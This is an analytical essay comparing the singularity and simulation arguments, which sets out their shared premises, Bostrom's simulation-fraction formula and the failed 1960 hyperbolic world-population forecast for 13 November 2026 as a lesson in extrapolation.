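# Extrapolation in the singularity and simulation arguments: shared assumptions and how they are criticised

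## The two arguments and where they came from

The singularity argument and the simulation argument both draw conclusions about minds from the growth of computing power. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and philosophers developed the singularity argument between the 1950s and 2010. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the simulation argument its standard form in a 2003 paper, and it has a forerunner in the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both arguments depend at some point on extrapolation, inferring values outside the range of the data by assuming that the pattern in the data continues.

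The singularity argument is that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could then design a better one still. Each improvement would speed up the next, and this *intelligence explosion* would soon produce *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The *singularity* is the period in which machine intelligence grows so fast that it causes a break in human history.

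The simulation argument concerns a more distant future than the singularity argument, with more powerful computers. Bostrom calls a civilisation *posthuman* if it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and the available matter and energy permit. Such a civilisation could run huge numbers of *ancestor simulations*, which are computer simulations of the whole mental history of humankind, with conscious inhabitants. If posthuman civilisations exist and run these simulations, simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else, and anyone who cannot tell which they are should bet on being simulated. So at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilisation at the human level becomes posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

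The *simulation hypothesis*, the claim that we live in a simulation, is one of the three outcomes that the argument allows, not its conclusion. *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) recommends dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three, which gives the hypothesis a probability of about one in three. Someone who finds the hypothesis absurd can still accept every step of the argument, but must then believe that civilisations like ours almost never reach the posthuman stage or almost never run ancestor simulations once there, and so cannot consistently expect our descendants to run them in large numbers.

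### From von Neumann's remark to Chalmers's analysis

The word "singularity" entered the subject in 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam published *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute to his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster pace of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) pointed out that von Neumann appeared to have ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman machines.

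The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the singularity argument in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Some people who quote the passage omit this condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century.

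The forecast failed. The mechanism does not depend on it, because nothing in Good's passage turns on how fast computers were improving in 1965.

Vinge made hardware growth the main basis for predicting when superhuman intelligence would arrive. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three needed better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Largely for that reason, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described one way the prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware performance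 would then start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) extended the hardware curve into a general law. He argued that evolution, whether biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to build the next. His main evidence was a plot of the computing speed that 1,000 dollars bought on 49 twentieth-century machines. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

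Kurzweil agreed with critics that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end, by 2019 at the latest. But he argued that computing power would keep growing because another technology takes over when the current one stops improving much. The evidence that a successor always arrives in time consists of four transitions, from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil extended this trend to predict that 1,000 dollars would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049.

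In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted that academics had mostly ignored the idea, and restated Good's reasoning as numbered premises and a conclusion. He kept the mechanism but dropped the hardware forecast, because he thought software was the bottleneck and hardware trends therefore couldn't show when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades, but put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

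These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) lists superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity as the features that careful accounts share. Kurzweil's account fits the last of these badly. He describes a rupture in human history but insists that growth rates stay finite, with no mathematical discontinuity.

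### Three shapes of growth

Whether acceleration leads to a break depends on the shape of the curve. *Exponential growth* has a constant doubling time. *Hyperbolic growth* has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. A *sigmoid*, or logistic curve, is S-shaped. It starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling.

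In the table below, all three curves start at 1, and *t* is the number of periods elapsed. The exponential doubles every period, the hyperbola reaches infinity after ten periods, and the sigmoid has a ceiling of 100.

| Periods elapsed (*t*) | Exponential: 2ᵗ | Hyperbolic: 10 ÷ (10 − *t*) | Sigmoid: 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
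| 5 | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | infinite | 91 |

After one period the exponential and the sigmoid differ by one per cent, which few real measurements could detect. After ten they differ by a factor of eleven. The hyperbola is the lowest of the three curves for nearly all ten periods. Its first doubling takes five periods, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, and it overtakes the exponential only in the last hundredth of the tenth period. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve of this family that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

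Hyperbolic growth also appears in the singularity literature, in what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. He traces it to the AI writers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers notes that physical law rules this out, but he concludes that speed might rise to the physical limit, which is probably far above the speed of the human brain.

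Kurzweil calls his own curve a double exponential, because the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. The doubling time shrinks, as it does on a hyperbola, but too slowly to reach zero at any date. His singularity is a very steep stretch of a smooth curve, and it looks vertical only to the people living through it.

### Moravec's estimates and Bostrom's argument

Forecasting when computers will match brains requires measuring both in the same units. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998), who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, based his conversion on the retina, which he described as detecting edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,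 so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. By extending the historical fall in the price of computing, he predicted cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounted that his earlier estimates were lower. He started in the 1970s with 10¹² operations a second, moved to 10¹³ in the 1980s when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and reached 10¹⁴ when he scaled by volume instead. The requirement had risen a hundredfold, but the date hardly moved. In the 1980s he expected a sufficient machine for 10,000 dollars by about 2020 or 2030. Later he expected one for 1,000 dollars by about 2030, because prices had fallen faster than he had assumed. A factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, so at one doubling a year it adds less than seven years. Even very large errors about the brain therefore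 change forecasts of this type relatively little, but an error about whether the doubling continues could change them much more.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) also wondered what the descendants of such machines might do with their power. He calculated that if 100 atoms can store one bit, the matter of the solar system could hold 10³⁰ cities, each with a million people and their surroundings. Minds with these resources might occasionally recall the human past in such detail that the people in it would be alive again. Even if this took an infinitesimal part of their effort, they would replay all of human history many times over. Moravec concluded that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays.

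Moravec put it more bluntly in a 1995 *Wired* interview with the journalist Charles Platt, now in Elon University's archive of predictions. He said that robots will re-create us any number of times, while the original world exists "at most, only once", so statistically we are much likelier to be in a copy. When Bostrom's paper became well known, Platt (2007), in *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation*, protested that Moravec had presented the identical concept first.

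Platt is right that Moravec came first and that he counted copies against one original, but calling the two arguments identical goes too far. Moravec assumes that the robots will arrive and will bother to simulate us, so he goes directly to the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom allowed that either assumption might be false, which gave him the first two of his three propositions. He also supplied a formula for the fraction of people who are simulated and a rule for getting from that fraction to one's own credence in being simulated.

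Moravec and Bostrom both hold that a simulated person can be conscious. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) holds that the inhabitants of a simulation live their lives whether or not anyone outside looks at the output. He also concludes that the moving atoms of a rock, under a suitable interpretation, amount to a mind. Bostrom relies only on the much weaker claim that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the brain's processing in fine detail, for instance down to single synapses.

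### Shared authors and shared numbers

Many of Bostrom's footnotes cite the singularity literature. He cites Kurzweil, Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and himself for the view that conscious machines may be only a few decades away. His own *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He bases his picture of far-future hardware on Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that performs 10²¹ instructions a second. His low estimate of the brain's computing power is Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second, and his higher estimate is his own, based on synapses.

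Bostrom uses that low estimate differently from Moravec. Moravec intended it for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and he said it was probably too little to simulate the neurons themselves. Bostrom's assumption about consciousness is safest for simulations much more detailed than those programs.

Writers on the singularity also borrow from writers on simulation. Vinge cites Moravec for the steady curve of hardware progress. Chalmers names Moravec and Bostrom among the few academics who had taken the singularity seriously. In the same paper, he defends the view that a system with the brain's internal computational structure would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. The simulation argument needs some version of that view. Chalmers later wrote a book about simulated worlds, *Reality+* (2022).

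Because the two literatures have so much in common, they do not corroborate each other much. If Moravec's conversion from retina to brain is wrong, both contain the mistake. Both also reason from existing computers to minds that do not yet exist. This is the best reason to judge them together, since anyone who doubts that step in one argument has to check whether the same doubt applies to the other.

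An objection to one argument does not always apply to the other. Vinge's and Kurzweil's predictions depend on computing improving at a certain pace. Bostrom says that his argument works just as well if the posthuman stage is hundreds of thousands of years away, so a century without progress in chips would invalidate their dates but not his argument. A proof that no computer program can be conscious would defeat the simulation argument but not Chalmers's singularity argument, because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, and an unconscious machine could still design its successor.

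## Writing out the premises of both arguments

Chalmers numbered the steps of the singularity argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to name the step that fails. Numbering the steps of the simulation argument too lets a reader see which premises the arguments share and what happens to each conclusion if a shared premise is false.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three grades of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

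1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, an effective ban or a general loss of interest would each be a defeater. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because doing so would make his conclusion trivially true. He admits that the line is blurry, since a shortage of resources might be a defeater or might mean that the capacity was never there.

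Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do so much faster. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because intelligence may have evolved through extraordinary luck, and anyone making the argument would have to live on a planet where it did evolve.

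Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will produce AI by an *extendible method*, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms usually qualify, but biological reproduction doesn't, because doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because a more faithful copy of an average brain is still an average brain. This is a difficulty for Chalmers, since emulation is his main support for the first premise. He answers that people could speed emulations up, modify them, or use them to find an extendible method.

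For the third premise, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction. The first machine that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some margin δ. If every machine can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, enough repetitions lead to AI++. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which states that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

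A small calculation shows how much the argument depends on this thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, and AI++ requires a hundred times human capability, 49 generations are enough. If the gains instead halve each time, as in Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The first machine is the same in both cases, so building it would not reveal which case is true.

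The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a shrinking series like this reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a fixed minimum for δ, so the induction is valid and McDermott's objection is to the proportionality thesis. This is correct, but it doesn't defend the thesis. Chalmers had earlier supported it by pointing out that a modest difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing of importance. But he also wrote that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

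A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley suggested an analogue, perhaps a parody, in which we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. These include training teachers, so the superteacher trains still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" follows. Chalmers doubts this, because the limited capacity of pupils' brains may lead to diminishing returns. The teacher's argument has the same form as Good's, so anyone who accepts only Good's argument must identify a fact about designing machines that justifies treating the two differently.

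Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it names a single measurable thing. In this version, increasing some capacity, perhaps programming ability, must increase the ability to create systems with more of that capacity. A capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science, must then rise with it. This avoids the dispute about IQ, but the argument can now also fail if programming ability explodes while the ability to solve social problems stays the same.

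### Counting simulated people

Bostrom did not number his premises, but three are easy to extract:

1. A computer that reproduces a brain's processing in fine enough detail has conscious experiences. This is a modest form of *substrate independence*, the thesis that a mind can exist on any material that carries out the right computation.
2. A posthuman civilisation could run a huge number of ancestor simulations with a tiny part of its resources.
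3. If a fraction *x* of observers like you live in simulations and nothing tells you which you are, your credence that you live in one should be *x*. This is the *indifference principle*.

Between the second premise and the third comes a piece of counting, which uses five quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations.
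- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

Take C civilisations. Between them they contain C × H people who live ordinary, unsimulated lives before any posthuman stage. Of these civilisations, C × f_P × f_I become posthuman and run simulations. Each runs N of them, with H people in each, so the number of simulated people is C × f_P × f_I × N × H. Dividing the simulated people by everyone, C and H cancel, which leaves

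f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1).

The product f_P f_I N is the number of simulated people for every unsimulated one. When it equals 1, half of all people live in simulations.

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, so f_P = f_I = 0.01. The result then depends on N, the number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. If N is 1,000,000, the product f_P × f_I × N is 100 and f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99, so people should be almost certain that they live in a simulation. If N is 1,000, the product is 0.1 and f_sim is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so the odds are ten to one against.

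Bostrom's three alternatives follow if N is extremely large. In that case, the product f_P × f_I × N is also large and f_sim is close to 1, unless f_P or f_I is close to 0. His first alternative is that f_P is close to 0, and his second is that f_I is close to 0. If f_sim is close to 1, the indifference principle implies the third, that we almost certainly live in a simulation.

How close to zero f_P or f_I must be depends on N. For f_sim to be no higher than 0.99, the product of f_P, f_I and N can be at most 99. If N is a million, at least one of f_P and f_I must be below one in 100. If N is a trillion, at least one must be below one in 100,000. But if N is only 1,000, both can be as high as 0.31, which is not close to zero. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* objects to this kind of vagueness in later versions of the argument, and concludes that words for "very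 small" and "very many" made the results look more impressive than they are.

Cancelling H also assumes that civilisations that run simulations had as many people, on average, as those that don't. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out that they may have had far fewer. Suppose there are two civilisations, one of 900 billion people that dies out and one of 100 billion that becomes posthuman and runs ten simulations of its past. The formula gives an f_sim of 5/6, but there are 1,000 billion simulated people and 1,000 billion unsimulated ones, so the true fraction is one half.

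They offer two repairs. The first assumes that the two kinds of civilisation do not differ astronomically in population, and their worked proof allows a factor of a million. The second counts only people at our own point in history. If we rank the people in each history by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, each history contains exactly one person whose rank is a billion, however many others it contains. Histories then count equally, and the original conclusion follows. Either repair works, but each adds an empirical premise that the 2003 paper did not state.

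In an infinite universe, "the fraction of all people" has no definite value. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, proposes using densities instead, by taking the value that the fraction inside a sphere approaches as the sphere grows without limit.

### The premises side by side

Writers on the singularity seldom list their assumptions about computing, but the computer scientist Marcus Hutter does in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He assumes that an idealised computer can calculate everything in nature, including human minds. He cites estimates of the brain's capacity at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. He thinks that Moore's law could hold for many more decades and that today's computers are far from the physical limits. He also sets aside all defeaters, meaning anything that could prevent a singularity. Someone defending the simulation argument could adopt most of these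 assumptions.

| Premise | Singularity argument | Simulation argument |
|---|---|---|
| Minds can be computed | Needed for intelligent behaviour only | Needed for conscious experience too |
| The cost is finite and roughly known | Fixes the date in hardware forecasts; the numbered version needs only a cost that people can meet within centuries | Limits N |
| Matter and energy suffice | For enough generations of machines to reach AI++ | For a very large number of ancestor simulations |
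| Progress continues | Up to AI++, within centuries | Up to the posthuman stage, at any speed |
| The power gets used | Someone builds each successor | Someone runs the simulations |
| Intelligence brings proportionate returns | Needed | Not needed |
| Simulated people are conscious | Not needed | Needed |
| The indifference principle holds | Not needed | Needed |

Both arguments share the premises in the first five rows, but they require different versions of them. Chalmers needs only a very weak premise about computing minds. If the physicist Roger Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might still build an artificial system that uses the same processes. That system would be AI, whether or not anyone would call it a computer. Bostrom needs a stronger premise, because his posthumans must be able to run minds as software in enormous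 numbers.

The fourth row is the *continuity premise*, the assumption that whatever has driven a trend will keep driving it over the range that matters. For Kurzweil, that range was a few decades of price and performance data. Bostrom extrapolates much further, from present computers to machines built out of planets. Energy limits also affect both arguments, which is why Winfield discusses human-level AI, the intelligence explosion and the simulated universe together in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*.

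### What happens when a premise fails

Suppose that progress stops for good, everywhere, long before the posthuman stage. If wars or bans stopped it, Chalmers's conclusion is still true, because he asserted it only for a world without defeaters, but it never applies to anything. If progress stopped because designers ran out of ways to improve their machines, one of his three premises is false and his argument fails.

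The reason for the halt makes no difference to Bostrom's argument. If f_P drops to one in a billion while f_I stays at 0.01 and N at a million, only about one person in 100,000 lives in a simulation. The simulation hypothesis is then almost certainly false, but the alternative that almost no civilisation becomes posthuman is true, and Bostrom claims only that at least one of the three alternatives is true. He explicitly allows this alternative to include a species that stays near its present level for a long time before it dies out, so it covers slow stagnation as well as sudden disaster.

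A halt on Earth alone would be weaker evidence about the fraction f_P, because f_P covers all human-level civilisations and ours could be unlucky. Bostrom gives the example of a giant meteor. Astronomers who saw one coming would have reason to expect human extinction without changing their view of how other civilisations fare.

The case in which posthumans could run simulations but don't works out similarly. Chalmers counts it as a defeater, and he thinks lack of motivation is the most likely one. Bostrom counts it as his second alternative, but it is hard to satisfy. With f_P at 0.01 and N at a million, f_I has to stay below one in 10,000 to keep simulated people in the minority. Almost all posthuman civilisations would have to lose the desire to run ancestor simulations, or almost all would have to enforce a ban on their own members. Bostrom suggests that posthumans might find these simulations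 scientifically worthless and have more efficient ways to enjoy themselves. That is plausible enough for many civilisations, but harder to believe of nearly all.

A more serious threat is that simulating ancestors might take vast resources, even by posthuman standards. Suppose half of all civilisations become posthuman and half of those are eager to simulate their ancestors, but each has the resources to do it only once. Then f_P = f_I = 0.5 and N = 1, so the product is 0.25 and f_sim is 0.2. Many civilisations become posthuman, many of those are interested, and most people are not simulated, so all three alternatives are false.

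This result is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's remark in his introduction that the part of the paper estimating posthuman computing power is "not philosophically necessary" and serves as an incentive to read the rest. He takes the enormous size of N directly from that part when he derives the three alternatives, which would not follow if N could be 1.

The remark can hold under certain definitions. Bostrom's fuller definition of f_I also covers civilisations in which only some individuals are interested, provided that they have the resources for a significant number of simulations. If the resource condition applies to every civilisation, one that has the resources for only one simulation does not count as interested, f_I is zero, and the second alternative is true. Bostrom and Kulczycki treat a civilisation as posthuman only once it can create ancestor simulations. If no civilisation ever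 can, f_P is zero and the first alternative is true.

With definitions like these, no discovery about the resources that computing requires can refute the argument, but the alternatives lose the meanings that made them alarming. Bostrom infers from a very low f_P that humanity will almost certainly go extinct before it becomes posthuman. But under the later definition, a civilisation could master every technology that physics allows, flourish for a billion years, and still not be posthuman, because no one could obtain the resources to run ancestor simulations. A low f_P would then be no reason to fear extinction. Similarly, a low f_I that resulted from a lack of resources would imply nothing about posthuman desires or laws.

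Bostrom's other wordings suggest that he intends the alarming version. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2009) writes of civilisations that go extinct before "technological maturity", a stage that a civilisation could reach even if it lacked the computing power to run simulations. In 2025 he wrote that the argument "relies crucially on non-obvious empirical premises about future technological abilities". This is the better description, because the estimate of computing power is unnecessary only for a version of the argument from which little of interest follows.

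His claim to need no assumption about the timescale is much sounder. The formula contains no dates, and f_P includes every civilisation that ever becomes posthuman, however long that takes. The one complication comes from the population problem, because if civilisations that never run simulations last long enough, their unsimulated inhabitants could outnumber the simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki calculate that if civilisations that run simulations have about 100 billion people beforehand, the others would need a million times as many to exceed the allowed factor. With 20 billion people alive at once, that would take roughly 100 million years without extinction or posthuman technology.

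### From the singularity to the simulation hypothesis

Because the arguments share premises, accepting one argument can commit a person to part of the other. In *Innocence Lost*, the philosopher Barry Dainton (2002) credited Bostrom with showing that if computing kept advancing at close to its present rate, we would very probably be living in a simulation. This omits the possibility, which Bostrom had left open, that posthumans would not be interested in running simulations of their ancestors.

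Ten years later, in *On singularities and simulations*, Dainton (2012) started from the intelligence explosion. AIs that design ever more intelligent AIs would end up with both superintelligence and massive computing power. They could then create and sustain virtual worlds far beyond anything now possible, and Dainton thinks we are possibly, or even probably, among the inhabitants. The paper appeared in a symposium on Chalmers's analysis of the singularity. The symposium's editor, Awret (2012), reports in *Introduction* that Dainton relies on his own version of Bostrom's argument.

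Bostrom's formula shows how strong the link between the two arguments is. If only one civilisation in a million becomes posthuman (f_P), simulated people will not outnumber the rest even if every posthuman civilisation runs a million simulations (N). Someone who expects a singularity, and thinks other civilisations have similar prospects, might put f_P at 0.5. With N still at a million, simulated people are then the majority unless the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running such simulations (f_I) is one in 500,000 or lower. An optimist about technology can't reject the simulation hypothesis by arguing that almost no civilisations become posthuman, which is the easiest objection, and has to maintain that almost no posthumans want to simulate their ancestors. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, calls the step from expecting such simulations to believing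 oneself in one an "epistemic dependency".

Someone could accept the singularity argument without concluding that we are probably simulated. A singularity on Earth would not prove that f_P, the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, is high elsewhere, although Bostrom sees no reason to think our civilisation special. AI++, meaning AI far beyond human level, might also exist without anyone building computers on the scale that ancestor simulations require. And if no program can be conscious, there are no simulated people to count. Dainton tried to answer this last objection in 2002 by extending the argument to a world in which computers cannot sustain consciousness.

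In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers did not dispute the link. He answered Dainton instead on whether people in a simulation would be wrong about almost everything. Chalmers had argued that they would not, since their tables and chairs would exist but would fundamentally consist of computation. Dainton objected that a computation does not constitute real space unless its underlying processes have the right spatial arrangement. Chalmers considers this the best way to resist his view. He answers that relativity and quantum mechanics already cast doubt on space as we intuitively picture it, and that we still use the word for whatever plays the role of space in physics and in our experience. Something in a simulation could play that role too. Whether or not he is right, this reply concerns what a simulated world would be like and does not change the probability Dainton gives for our living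 in one.

Chalmers came closer to the link in his reply to another philosopher, Jesse Prinz. Prinz had argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already and we are its simulated products. Our makers would then probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers had some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but doubted the danger. He suggested that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of universe simulations at once, leave them unattended as scientists do overnight, and collect the statistics at the end. Simulators who are not watching have little reason to feel threatened. But if those millions of simulations contain people like us, they also raise N, which makes it more likely that we are in one.

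## Testing the shape of a curve: the population forecast for 13 November 2026

The continuity premise usually enters an argument as a curve drawn through past data, so the first thing to check is whether the data support that shape. World population is a good case to practise on because an old forecast of it has just come due. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted 24 estimates of world population with a hyperbola that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the actual population at around 8.3 billion.

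### How the formula reaches infinity

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. A larger human population can cooperate on a larger scale to overcome natural limits and develop better technology, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

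In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

A much weaker link between size and growth has the same effect. If each doubling raised the growth rate by only 7 per cent, every doubling would take about 93 per cent as long as the one before, and the population would still reach infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. The population avoids this only if the doubling times shrink more slowly than by a fixed percentage. For example, their sum has no limit if they shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, as in Kurzweil's double exponential.

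The 24 estimates ran from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and *t* is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that anyone can approximate the formula by dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula ÷ actual |
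|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 | about 240 |

### Why the fit seemed to last until the 1990s

The formula predicted population well for three decades. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was larger than the formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula first lost accuracy in about 1993.

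The formula's agreement with the actual population in the early 1990s is weaker evidence than it looks. Its estimate was too low in 1975 and too high in 2000, so it had to match the actual population at some point in between.

The failure is visible much earlier in growth rates. In the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7 per cent in 1968, 2.1 per cent in 1980, 2.9 per cent in 1993 and 14 per cent in 2020. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. A check in 1980 would therefore have found the rate falling when the formula required it to rise. The supposed mechanism, that more people means faster growth, stopped working about 25 years before the headcount showed it, because a population is the accumulated result of all earlier growth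 and responds slowly when growth changes.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than raise more children. He thinks legislation explains little of it, because only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, imposed birth control nationwide.

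The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people might choose smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but the paper considered ways to reduce family size. Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to roughly halve the birth rate. They mentioned laws and heavy taxes on families with more than two children as possible methods. They did not foresee that prosperity would do much to lower birth rates. Their equation uses the growth rate as a measure of the standard of living, so richer populations always grow faster.

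### What the error margin covers

The date had an error margin of five and a half years either way, so the fit allowed any date from mid-2021 to mid-2032. Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. An uneventful 13 November is therefore only weak evidence against the forecast. The size of the population is much stronger evidence, because even if doomsday is moved to the last date within the margin, with the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 33 billion people today.

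The margin failed because it measured only how precisely the 24 estimates fixed the constants of a hyperbola, not whether a hyperbola was the right curve. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, a later analysis, fitted a related curve to population and economic data and got 2052, give or take ten years, a range that does not overlap with the earlier one.

The 7 per cent deviation has a similar weakness, since it depends on the estimates available in 1960. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 0, but the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for the year 1, used in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), is 231 million. That paper also reports an almost perfect fit between world output and the square of world population, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But its data end in 1973, only five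 years after population growth peaked, so they contain very little that could have counted against the fit.

Von Foerster and colleagues offered two reassurances about their date. The first was that they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. This is right in years, but their mechanism depends on the number of people. By the formula's own figures, the data covered slightly less than five doublings of the population, and the next five would take only from 1958 to 2024, when there would be 87 billion people. Measured in doublings, the extrapolation covered a range at least as long as all their data.

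"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also argues that its method would have worked in the past. With the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are measured against the date calculated in the paper itself. The exercise therefore shows only that the older estimates lie near the same curve as the newer ones, even though it resembles a test on data that the forecaster had not seen.

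### Whether the authors meant it

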